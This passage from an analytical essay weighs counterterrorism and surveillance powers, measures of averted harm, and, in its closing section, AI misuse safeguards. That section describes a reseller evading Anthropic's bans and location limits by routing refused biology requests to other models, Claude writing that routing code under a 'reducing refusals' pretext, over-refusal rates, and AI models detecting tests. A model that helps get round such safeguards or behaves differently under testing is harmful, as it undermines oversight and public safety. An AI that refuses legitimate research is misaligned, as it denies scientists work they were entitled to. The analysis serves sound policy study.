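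Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) reports that Section 702 expired at midnight on 12 June, the first lapse since 2008, after talks collapsed over President Trump's choice of a housing official, Bill Pulte, as acting director of national intelligence. A month later, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found lawmakers in no rush to bring it back.

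Lawmakers could wait partly because the surveillance continues even if the law lapses. The surveillance court approved a year of collection on 17 March 2026, and the Brennan Center, a legal institute, explains that such approvals stay valid after the statute expires. Yahoo tested this in 2008 by refusing to hand over data during an earlier gap, and the court ordered it to comply.

The real deadline is therefore 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported in November that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived. Senator Ron Wyden and others, who have long wanted the government to need a warrant, opposed renewal without major reforms. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters planned to attach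 renewal to the annual defence bill. Members who opposed the surveillance would then have to vote against the entire defence bill to block renewal.

### Small cash transactions near the border

In March 2025 FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports, ordered cheque-cashing shops, money changers and similar businesses in 30 postal areas of California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200, instead of the usual $10,000. Under the order, the details of someone who cashed a $250 pay cheque in one of those areas would go into a federal database.

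FinCEN said the order was meant to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money. Businesses sued, saying the paperwork could ruin them, and federal judges in Texas and California blocked the order for those businesses. When the order ran out in September, FinCEN issued another with a threshold of $1,000.

FinCEN's local order served the same purpose as the power behind it, so it isn't mission creep, though it looks similar. Congress created the power to issue such orders in 1988 as part of a law against drugs. The government had labelled several cartels terrorist organisations the month before the order, but the power did not depend on that label. FinCEN did cut the reporting threshold to a fiftieth of its usual level, which predictably produced a large number of reports on people cashing their wages. The order should therefore be criticised for false positives. Mission creep would become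 a valid complaint too if immigration officers began searching the reports for people to deport.

### The ban on Palestine Action

Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 lets the home secretary ban an organisation that is "concerned in terrorism". Its definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property meant to influence the government and advance a political cause. While Parliament was debating the bill, ministers reassured members who worried that it might cover protest groups such as Greenpeace.

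Palestine Action was a protest group that broke into and damaged sites linked to the arms trade with Israel. In June 2025 its activists got into an air force base and sprayed paint into the engines of two military aircraft. The government banned the group from 5 July, citing this incident and violence at some earlier break-ins. Belonging to the group or inviting support for it became punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Over the following months, police arrested more than 2,000 people, most for holding signs supporting the group.

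In February 2026 the High Court ruled the ban unlawful. It found that only a very small number of the group's actions amounted to terrorism, and that the ban interfered too much with freedom of speech and assembly. The ban stayed in force while the government appealed.

Ministers had given their reasons in public, and the House of Commons had voted for the ban by 385 to 26, so it meets the definition of open expansion, but only just. The same order banned two other groups, one of them a neo-Nazi network called Maniacs Murder Cult, and members of Parliament had to accept or reject all three bans together. The definition of terrorism was also already wide enough in 2000 to cover a group like this. Only ministers' restraint had prevented such a ban, and later ministers don't have to show the same restraint.

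Prosecutors could have charged the activists who damaged the aircraft with the ordinary crimes they had committed. This milder option would not have made it an offence for a retired teacher to hold up a sign.

### The case for using what you have

Defenders of reuse can fairly say that threats change. More than 100,000 Americans died of drug overdoses in 2023, over 30 times as many people as the September 11 attacks killed. If a tool built to catch terrorists can reduce that number, its original purpose is a poor reason not to use it. Investigators who wait years for a plot also lose their skills, and taxpayers are entitled to ask how they spend their time. Limiting Prevent, the British counter-radicalisation programme, to people with a clear ideology, as some critics wanted, would have excluded the Southport killer.

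A new use can therefore be worth having, but it still needs its own justification. A power designed for catastrophes has a very low threshold for action, and that threshold should rise when the harm is smaller. In the earlier example of a $100 billion plot, a one in 100 million chance that someone was a plotter was enough to justify a $1,000 investigation. For a drug dealer who will do $1 million of harm, the same investigation requires a chance of about one in 1,000. Someone who uses the power against drug dealers without raising the threshold is acting on a probability 100,000 times too low.

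Reusing a prevention program for other purposes can also damage its original mission. Parents are less likely to give a warning like the one from Abdulmutallab's father if they think it might get the rest of the family deported. Assigning investigators to drug cases when they have no plots to work on makes sense only if they return when a plot appears, and a manager who has promised the city a certain number of drug arrests will not want to release them.

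### Powers that shrank

People who warn about mission creep sometimes talk as if emergency powers only ever grow. Several have shrunk or disappeared.

The Terrorism Act used to let British police stop and search people without suspicion. In the year to March 2010 they used this power on 101,248 people in Great Britain and arrested 506, none of them for terrorism. A protester and a journalist whom police had stopped near a London arms fair took the government to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in their favour in 2010. The government restricted the power that summer, and Parliament later replaced it with a much narrower one.

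In the United States, Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records in 2015. Three other surveillance powers expired in March 2020, and Congress did not renew them. The government had told Congress that it had never used one of them, which was for tracking "lone wolf" foreign terrorists. Requests for delayed-notice warrants have also declined, from nearly 19,500 in fiscal 2020, according to U.S. Courts, to about 17,000 in 2023.

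Mission creep is not inevitable. Outsiders could usually see what was happening in these cases because somebody published a number, leaked a document or sued. U.S. Courts publishes its count of secret searches only because a 2005 law requires it. Sunset clauses, which make a power expire unless lawmakers renew it, helped in some cases. However, the lapse of Section 702 had more to do with Bill Pulte than with any decision that the power had gone too far.

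Institutions seem to last longer than legal powers. Fusion centres survived the Senate's report, and David Viola of John Jay College told Stateline that the partnerships between agencies formed after 2001 are "going nowhere, for better or worse". Jessica Katzenstein, an anthropologist who studies the police, similarly says that officers find it very hard to give up technology once they have built their work around it. These few cases can't prove a general rule, but it makes sense that repealing a legal provision is easier than closing an office where 50 people work.

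### Questions to ask about a new regime

These questions would have separated the real cases of mission creep from the others fairly well. They apply both to a police database and to an AI company that starts by reporting would-be bomb-makers and later refers other users to the police.

1. What threat did officials name when they asked for the power, and do the rules limit it to that threat? If not, the power is already wider than its justification, as with delayed-notice warrants.
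2. What share of its use concerns that threat today, and does anyone outside the agency know?
3. Would the new use have justified creating the power, at the same action threshold, if the original threat had never existed?
4. Who approved the new use, and could they have rejected it without also rejecting something they wanted?
5. What do the staff do in a year with no real threats, and what do their managers count as success?
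6. If the power ended tomorrow, whose work would stop? If the answer is mostly drug squads and immigration officers, it has become a power for drug squads and immigration officers.

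## Measuring harm that did not happen

A year without attacks may mean that a preventive measure worked, that it did nothing and nobody happened to attack, or that there was never much of a threat. Nobody can observe the harm that would have occurred without the measure, so an official defending its budget and a critic who wants to cut it can both cite the same quiet year as evidence.

Few attacks may occur because the threat was smaller than officials believed. After September 2001, American intelligence thought as many as 5,000 al-Qaida operatives might be at large in the country, according to *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, found just over 50 cases in the next twelve years in which Islamist terrorists planned or committed violence in the United States. The terrorists in these cases killed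 19 people. The authorities may have deported or frightened off some of the other suspected operatives, but it is hard to believe that they did this to thousands of people and left so little trace.

### How long a quiet period has to be

Suppose a catastrophe happens at random, once every 20 years on average, and a government introduces a measure against it. If the measure does nothing, the chance of seeing no catastrophe for t years is e^(−t/20), where e is about 2.718. If it halves the risk, the chance is e^(−t/40).

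| Years without a catastrophe | Chance if the measure does nothing | Chance if it halves the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 88% |
| 10 | 61% | 78% |
| 20 | 37% | 61% |
| 60 | 5% | 22% |

By convention, researchers start to doubt that a result is luck when luck would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. If a catastrophe normally happens once every 20 years on average, a prevention program would need 20 × ln(20), or about 60 years, without one to meet that standard, which is longer than most careers. For a catastrophe that happens once a century, it would need about 300 years.

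In the last column, a measure that halves the risk has only a 22 percent chance of producing 60 quiet years, so a government that insisted on this test would usually reject it even though it works.

Quiet years provide some evidence that a preventive measure works, but not much. If someone initially thinks the measure is equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing, 20 quiet years should raise their confidence that it works from 50 percent to only about 62 percent.

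A single attack is also weak evidence that a measure has failed. In this example, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the first ten years is 39 percent without the measure and 22 percent with it. Governments seldom reason this way after an attack. Within a year of the failed Christmas Day bombing of 2009, officials made it easier to put people on the watchlist, although one near-disaster in eight years could have happened whether or not the system worked well.

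The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that the risk would otherwise have stayed the same for 60 years. Risk changes as attackers copy one another, lose wars, run out of money and find new weapons.

### Averages that depend on one day

Even a long record can mislead if a few events cause most of the harm. By Mueller and Stewart's count, Islamist terrorists killed fewer than two people a year in the United States over the twelve years starting on 12 September 2001. Including the attacks of 11 September raises the average to about 250 a year.

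The worst event may not have happened yet. Suppose that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills ten million people. That adds 10,000 deaths to the true annual average, far more than all the attacks in the record contribute. But a 25-year record has a 97.5 percent chance of containing no such attack, in which case an analyst who averaged the record would miss nearly all of the danger.

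A low death toll so far is not a good reason to dismiss a threat, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of the danger either, because the same record could result from a one in 1,000 chance or a one in a million chance.

### The 54 plots

When officials cannot show that attacks have become rarer, they can claim to have stopped particular attacks. The best-documented attempt to check such a claim concerns the telephone records the NSA collected under Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act.

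Two weeks after Edward Snowden's first disclosures in June 2013, President Obama said that the government knew of at least 50 threats that surveillance had averted. ProPublica's *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) tracks later versions of this claim. A chart that the NSA declassified that July claimed only that its programmes had contributed to the government's understanding of terrorism on 54 occasions, and in many cases had made disruption possible. But the agency's director, Keith Alexander, gave a talk in Las Vegas the same month with a slide that read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED".

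Senator Patrick Leahy questioned Alexander about this at a hearing that autumn. According to a transcript on the blog emptywheel, Alexander agreed that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States.

The 54 also combined two programmes. One, under Section 702, covers the messages of foreigners abroad. The other, under Section 215, collected records of most Americans' telephone calls every day, including who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The NSA kept the records for five years. If its analysts reasonably suspected that a number was linked to terrorism, they could look up that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and their contacts in turn, a search of three "hops". If each telephone has 40 contacts, three hops from one suspect can reach more than 60,000 numbers.

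An independent federal watchdog examined the cases with access to classified files. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) found that only 12 of the 54 involved telephone records collected under Section 215. The board listed seven ways in which such records might help and counted how often each had happened. Some cases count more than once:

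| How the records might help | Cases |
|---|---|
| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Ranking leads quickly in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

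For each case, the board asked whether investigators could have got the same result without collecting everybody's records. One case, which officials had often cited, was the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was already monitoring an al-Qaida courier in Pakistan when it read emails to him from the plotter, Najibullah Zazi. The FBI identified Zazi by asking a company for his details, then followed him from Colorado to New York. The telephone records revealed an unknown number belonging to one of his accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the accomplice and did not arrest him until four months later.

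The one unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The NSA noticed an indirect link between his phone and a number in Somalia. But the FBI had investigated him a few years earlier, and his number had already come up in other investigations, so the board thought agents might well have found him anyway. It concluded that the programme had not made a concrete difference to the outcome of any investigation involving a threat to the United States.

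### What the board disagreed about

Three of the board's five members recommended ending the programme. Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented, though both wanted to restrict it immediately, for example by removing the third hop.

Brand argued that the records were valuable because they would be available immediately in an emergency. She thought it wrong to ask only whether they had already stopped a large plot, since their usefulness might not become clear until the next one. Some officials compared the programme to a burglar alarm, which is worth having even if nobody has broken in yet.

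Brand is right about the logic. If a plot in which the records would be decisive occurs on average once every 20 years, the chance of seeing none in the programme's first seven years is 70 percent. The lack of a success was therefore weak evidence of the programme's value, for the same reason that a lack of attacks is.

The board examined cases in which the programme was used and found that, in nearly every one, investigators got the same information another way. The intelligence agencies had chosen these cases as their successes, so the rest were probably no more impressive. The programme had also given no warning of the subway plot, the Christmas Day bomb or a failed car bomb in Times Square in 2010.

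Supporters also argued that the programme could have prevented the September 11 attacks. In early 2000 the NSA was listening to calls between an al-Qaida safe house in Yemen and the future hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar, without knowing that he was calling from San Diego. The board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number and could have asked American telephone companies who had been calling it, without needing a record of everybody else's calls.

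Cook objected that the board paid too much attention to stopping attacks. Ruling out an American connection, as happened in five of the 12 cases, frees investigators for other work and can spare innocent people an investigation. This is a fair point, but almost any database will rule something out, so that benefit alone can hardly justify recording most of the country's calls. Cook herself agreed that the government had not shown the programme, as it then stood, to be worth its risks to privacy.

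### A hundred million dollars for two reports

Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower programme in which telephone companies kept the records. The NSA needed a court order to obtain records within two hops of a suspect.

The replacement cost about $100 million over four years. The NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports based on it, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program* (2020). According to Setzer's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail* (2020), the FBI looked into someone after one of the two reports and decided to take no further action. The other report provided new information about a known telephone number and led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

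That comes to $50 million for each report that gave the FBI new information. A report that stopped a massacre could be worth far more, but neither of these two is known to have stopped anything.

The NSA had also received records it was not entitled to, and it suspended the programme in early 2019. That summer the Trump administration still repeated the burglar alarm argument, asking Congress to make the legal power permanent in case the NSA needed it again. Congress let the power expire in March 2020.

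Investigators could audit the telephone programmes in this way because each use left a file, which they could read to ask what would have happened without the records. This method does not work for deterrence, since a plotter who gives up because he thinks the government is watching leaves no file.

### How many attacks would justify the cost

Break-even analysis does not require counting averted attacks. An analyst starts with the cost of a measure and calculates how many attacks there would have to be for the measure to pay for itself. Readers can then decide whether that number is believable.

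Mueller and Stewart's version needs only the cost of the measure, the loss from one attack, and the share of the risk that the measure removes:

attacks per year without the measure = cost per year / (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

Suppose a measure costs $10 billion a year, an attack would cost $5 billion, and the measure removes half the risk:

$10 billion / ($5 billion × 0.5) = 4

The measure breaks even if there would be four attacks a year without it, because it would prevent two of them and save $10 billion. The figure of four is easily misread as the number of attacks the measure has to prevent.

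Mueller and Stewart applied the formula to the growth in American spending on domestic counterterrorism after September 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. They assumed that the extra spending removed half the risk:

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks needed without any counterterrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 300 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year |
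| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years |

They concluded that the increase was too large, because it would be justified only if an attack the size of the Boston bombing would otherwise happen nearly every day, which nobody seriously expects. The FBI's counterterrorism spending was easier to justify. It was about $3 billion a year, and assuming it removed 90 percent of the risk, it would pay for itself if an attack the size of September 11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years.

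The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) does a similar calculation in lives. If preventing a death from terrorism is worth $15 million, the $72 billion that the federal government spent in 2016 would have had to prevent about 4,800 deaths to break even. Cato contrasts this with the seven people a year whom Islamist terrorists had killed since September 2001. But those people died despite the spending, so that figure doesn't measure how many would have died without it. To break even, the spending would have to prevent more than 99.8 percent of the deaths from terrorism that would otherwise occur, which is hard to believe but not impossible.

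### Whether the losses are too low

One objection to Mueller and Stewart is that they underestimate the cost of an attack. They value a life at the usual $6 million to $7 million, although a study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested doubling this for terrorism because people fear it more. But deaths account for $20 billion of the $200 billion loss they attribute to September 11, so doubling the value of a life would raise the total by only a tenth.

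A government's response to an attack matters much more. Mueller and Stewart leave the wars that followed September 11 out of the loss. If the loss includes the $6 trillion that Preble attributes to those wars and other campaigns, the extra $75 billion a year breaks even at about one such attack every 40 years, a rate many people would find plausible.

They reply that the spending did not replace the wars, since the United States paid for both. That is true of 2001, but it doesn't address the case for preventing the next attack in order to avoid the next war. An official who expects the government to overreact again has a reason to count the cost of the overreaction, although it would still be cheaper to overreact less.

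Some losses from terrorism may be smaller than they seem. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) found that terrorism can hurt tourism and foreign investment, but only briefly, and that some of the activity moves to other parts of the economy. For example, a tourist who avoids New York may spend the money in Chicago.

Officials also say they have stopped plots they cannot discuss. Mueller and Stewart doubt there were many, because the police are usually quick to announce a success. The Washington Post reporter Dana Priest asked officials who made this claim to give examples, even in general terms, and received none.

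Mueller and Stewart give two reasons to doubt that security measures made many would-be attackers give up. There were few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new security was in place, and a determined terrorist who finds one target guarded can choose another. Both reasons are more convincing for shootings and small bombs than for nuclear weapons, which have few substitutes and require materials that are hard to get.

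Break-even analysis helps least with the largest attacks. A measure that costs $10 billion a year and halves the risk of a $5 trillion attack pays for itself if the attack would otherwise happen once every 250 years. It would take 750 years without an attack to cast serious doubt on that rate, so judging the measure still requires guessing how often attacks would happen without it.

The method is more useful for comparing two measures against the same threat, because the unknown frequency of attacks affects both equally. Mueller and Stewart note that armed air marshals and full-body scanners together cost almost as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work, but seem to reduce the risk very little beyond what other measures already do. If so, the FBI's work is the better use of money whether attacks are common or rare.

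### Deaths on the road

Preventive measures can also cause harm, which can be nearly as hard to see as the harm they avert. From the end of 2002, American airports had to screen all checked bags. The economists Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon estimated how new security measures affected travel by comparing airports that introduced them at different times. They found that baggage screening reduced the number of passengers, while the federal takeover of passenger screening made little difference. They estimated that airlines lost about $1.1 billion.

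Some of the people who gave up flights drove instead, and driving is much more dangerous than flying. The Dish's *Death By Security Theater* (2012) cites the Cornell research as finding that passenger numbers fell by about 5 percent over five years and that more than 100 extra people died on the roads. An essay quoted in Schneier on Security's *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (2013) cites an estimate of 500 or more extra road deaths a year.

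These figures are too far apart to average. They may differ because they cover different periods, since about 125 deaths in three months would be 500 in a year. If the higher figure is right, airport security caused as many deaths every six years as the September 11 attacks, and it would have to stop a great deal of terrorism to prevent more deaths than it caused. If the lower figure is right, reaching that toll would take about 150 years, and the deaths hardly affect the case for screening.

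The families of people killed in a bombing know the cause, but nobody can name the drivers who died this way, because their crashes look like any other fatal road accident.

### What the research shows

For their 2006 review, Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism for every study that had tested whether a counterterrorism measure works. They found seven that were even moderately rigorous.

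Metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings, but other kinds of attack increased, which suggests that some terrorists changed their methods. Fortifying embassies and punishing hijackers more harshly had no clear effect. Retaliation, such as the American air raid on Libya in 1986, was followed by more attacks in the short run.

Hijacking provided the clearest result because it had been common. Hijackers seized more than 130 American aircraft between 1968 and 1972, so a fall after airports began screening every passenger in January 1973 was easy to see. The cause of the fall was still hard to identify, because in February 1973 Cuba, where many of the hijackers had wanted to go, agreed to prosecute them or send them back.

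Later reviewers have found little more evidence, at least on some questions. In 2020, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues reviewed police programmes meant to reduce violent extremism by building ties with communities, and found only one study good enough to include.

Money laundering is common, so its controls ought to be easier to assess than those against terrorism. In 2020 the researcher Ronald Pol asked in the title of an article whether they were "the world's least effective policy experiment". He estimated that governments recover about $3 billion of roughly $3 trillion in criminal proceeds a year:

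$3 billion / $3 trillion = 0.1 percent

He also estimated that businesses spend more than a hundred times as much on complying with the rules as governments recover from criminals.

Critics can dispute nearly every part of this. The $3 trillion is a guess, because criminals don't disclose their finances, and companies that complain about the cost of regulation have a reason to overstate it. More importantly, money recovered is a poor measure of money laundering controls, because the controls might also deter some crimes, make others less profitable, or help to convict people whose money is never found. For example, in most of their cases, American tax investigators find reports produced by these controls about the main subject.

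Even if Pol's figures were wrong by a factor of ten, the recovery rate would still be tiny, so defenders of the controls must show that these reduce crime in some other way. They have produced little evidence of this. In 2018 Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday asked whether anyone could evaluate the system without better data.

### Testing the defences

Because catastrophes are too rare to count, institutions count more frequent events. These proxies can be informative, but people can improve the number without improving safety, especially if their budget or promotion depends on the number.

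In a red-team test, people pretend to be attackers. In 2015 the American press reported that undercover testers had got fake weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. This revealed more about the checkpoints than years without a bombing had. A year without a bombing could mean that screeners catch bombers, that the sight of the checkpoint deters them, or that very few people try. The test helps to separate these explanations, because if screeners miss almost everything, catching bombers at the checkpoint is not what keeps passengers safe.

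A manager can game a red-team test by warning the staff. In April 2006 a TSA official emailed airports that people were testing security and described what to look out for. Managers can also choose easy tests, or train staff to recognise the testers' usual fake bomb. AI models may also detect tests. The best protection is to have outsiders design the tests and keep the timing secret, though they can only try attacks they have thought of.

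### Checking at random

Institutions can estimate how much a detector misses through random checks, such as opening some of the bags that a machine has cleared. Tax agencies audit some returns at random for the same reason.

Random checks need very large samples when the threat is rare. If a random check of n people finds no plotters, we can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 3 in n people are plotters. By the same rule, it takes about 60 years without a disaster to show that it happens less than once every 20 years. Showing that plotters make up less than one in ten million people would mean checking about 30 million people thoroughly. Random checks are therefore much better at finding common weaknesses, such as unlocked doors or accounts without passwords, than plotters.

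Staff can spoil a random check by choosing people who look quick to deal with, or by treating the random cases differently, as GAO suspected in the study of behaviour detection at airports. It is safer to let a computer choose and not tell the person doing the check which cases are random.

### Recording near misses

Near misses are usually far more common than disasters. American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported them confidentially to NASA since 1976, and people who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty. Investigators can therefore learn from thousands of incidents instead of a handful of crashes.

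Near misses are most useful when they have the same causes as disasters. Two aircraft that pass too close together might easily have collided. A hundred clumsy plots with home-made explosives may reveal little about the one group that could build a nuclear bomb.

A count of near misses or stopped threats can be too low or too high. If managers punish staff for near misses, staff stop reporting them and the organisation looks safer. If an agency gets money for stopping threats, its officials have a reason to call more things threats, which is roughly how 54 contributions to an understanding of terrorism came to be described as 54 thwarted attacks. A rise in reports may mean more danger, more honest reporting or officials calling more things threats, so reading the individual reports is usually more useful than counting them.

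### Introducing a measure in stages

If a government introduces a measure in some places before others, preferably in a random order, researchers can compare the places that have it with those that don't yet. Blalock and his colleagues could estimate the cost of baggage screening only because airports started it at different times.

A staged rollout is good for measuring effects on frequent events, such as false alarms, delays, complaints and ordinary crime, but it cannot measure the effect on catastrophes. If a country's airports suffer one major attack every 20 years, splitting them into two equal groups leaves each group with one every 40 years on average, so researchers would have to wait even longer.

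An agency that wants a good result can distort the comparison by starting with the places where the measure is most likely to succeed, or by sending its best staff there. Attackers can also distort it by moving from protected places to unprotected ones. Each attack that moves is then counted twice in favor of the measure, once as a fall where it is in force and once as a rise where it is not, even if the total stays the same. To find out whether the measure has reduced the total, researchers also have to look at places outside both groups and at other kinds of attack, as Lum and her colleagues did with hijacking.

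## Preventing catastrophic misuse of AI

There is no known case of someone using an AI model to kill thousands of people. The companies trying to prevent such attacks have no past ones to learn from, and they can't count the ones they prevent. But unlike airport screeners and bank analysts, they have a record of what each user asked for and sometimes why.

### From a question to the police

If someone asks ChatGPT how to make a virus spread more easily, it will probably refuse, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions that could help people commit violence. OpenAI also uses software to check conversations for signs of harm. According to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), this software includes classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and dangerous), blocklists, and tools that match files against known illegal ones.

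If the software flags the conversation, a trained reviewer reads it in context and considers any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or pass the case on for a longer investigation. OpenAI tries to close a banned user's other accounts and prevent new ones, and users can appeal. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

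Later steps do more harm to an innocent user. A refusal wastes a minute of a novelist's time, while a referral to the police may bring armed officers to the house. So it makes sense for OpenAI to demand more evidence at each step, provided the reviewers have time to look for it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read.

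OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, uses the term "defense in depth" for a similar set of protections, from training the model to monitoring its use. But these layers may not fail independently, since the same cover story about vaccine research might get past the model, the classifier and the reviewer.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also uses classifiers to block dangerous requests about biology. Its tests in 2025 showed that its models could give experts little help, so it aimed the blocks mainly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. It can no longer rule out that its newest models would help experts, so when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked a wide range of biology requests that could serve either medicine or weapons. In the terms used for the chemical shop, this is closer to precaution than to prevention, because Anthropic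 acted without knowing whether the danger was real.

### How often the safeguards stop the wrong people

The most useful published error rates come from Anthropic's own researchers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological and other weapons. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reported that a later design refused only 0.05 percent of real traffic, or one request in 2,000. Since hardly anyone asks for help with a weapon, nearly all of those refusals are probably false positives.

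A classifier can have a low average refusal rate and still block a large share of requests on one subject, because most requests are about unrelated things such as recipes and spreadsheets. A refusal rate of 0.05 percent means 500 refusals per million requests. If 10,000 of those million requests are about biology and all the refusals fall on them, the classifier blocks 5 percent of biology questions. If all the refusals fall on 1,000 questions about viruses, it blocks half of those questions.

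Those figures also describe narrower safeguards than the ones on Fable 5. *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (The News International, 2026) reported on the refusals the day after the model's release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, but kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

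The 85 percent cut suggests that Anthropic thought most of the original blocks were unnecessary, but it is not an error rate. Suppose the classifier used to block 1,000 requests a day, five of them dangerous, and now blocks 150. If those 150 still include all five dangerous requests, the share of blocks that are correct has risen from 1 in 200 to 1 in 30 with no loss of protection. If the change let three of the five through, it may have been a terrible mistake. Anthropic does not seem to have published the figures needed to tell whether more dangerous requests now get through. There also seems to be no published false positive rate for either company's current safeguards on biology or hacking.

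Blocking help with hacking is hard because testing a company's defences involves many of the same steps as attacking them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra is the first model the company has placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such a model needs strong safeguards, but they can also hinder people trying to find and repair those flaws.

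### Virologists behind a relay

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of people using Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons.

The most elaborate case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help the chikungunya virus spread and evade the immune system. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform that sold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that kept no record of the conversations. If Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model.

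Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days under new identities. Claude then wrote much of the code that steered biology questions towards more permissive models, because the operator described the job as reducing excessive refusals. The operator's customers were scientists who disliked being blocked, so the case also illustrates researchers' complaints about the safeguards, though it is hard to use as an argument for loosening them.

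In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic uses classifiers to protect its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help.

The classifiers did not stop the other three cases. In one, a customer of a reseller got Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The application proposed removing a gene to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, mainly for medical purposes. Anthropic had designed its classifier to cover known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so the classifier let most of that work through.

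Anthropic banned the users, whom it describes as working scientists, and does not claim that they intended harm. It chose the five cases as illustrations, so they cannot show how often its safeguards work.

It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harm. The search selected activity by the institutions people worked for, so an effort's inclusion doesn't mean that it was a suspected weapons project or that Anthropic banned the people involved.

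### A false positive when nobody knows the intent

Nobody outside the laboratory knows whether the chikungunya researchers were harmless, and the researchers may not know either. Anthropic points out that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

Whether the block was a mistake therefore depends on what it was supposed to catch:

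| What the safeguard is meant to catch | The chikungunya request |
|---|---|
| Requests for dangerous knowledge | Correctly blocked |
| Customers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude | Correctly blocked |
| People who intend harm | Unknown |
| Work for a weapons programme | Unknown, perhaps even to the researchers |

Anthropic can measure its errors for the top two rows by checking a sample of requests and accounts, but the safeguard exists because of the bottom two. Anthropic could accurately report a false positive rate close to zero even if every scientist it blocked were trying to cure a disease. Analysts in cyber defence have a similar problem with alerts that correctly match a rule but turn out to be harmless. They can usually settle the question by asking a colleague, but Anthropic can't settle it by asking a virologist whether the work is for a vaccine.

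Anthropic said it banned the users in the two toxin cases because they had evaded its geographical restrictions. It can enforce that rule with confidence, as Shavell would recommend. The approach resembles John Ashcroft's plan to get suspected terrorists off the street for whatever offence they had committed, and it has a similar drawback. When a scientist is banned for hiding her location, Anthropic never has to decide whether her research was dangerous, and she has no occasion to argue about it.

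The harm from wrongly blocking this research is easy to underestimate, because only the scientist's irritation is easy to observe. Chikungunya causes fever and severe pain that can last for months, and it has no licensed treatment. If the blocked researchers would have found one a year sooner with Claude's help, patients wait an extra year for it and, like the extra drivers killed on American roads after airport security tightened, never know that a precaution harmed them. The block could still be right, since a virus that spreads better and evades the immune system could kill far more people than a late treatment would, but the size of each harm is a guess.

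### Vetting the user

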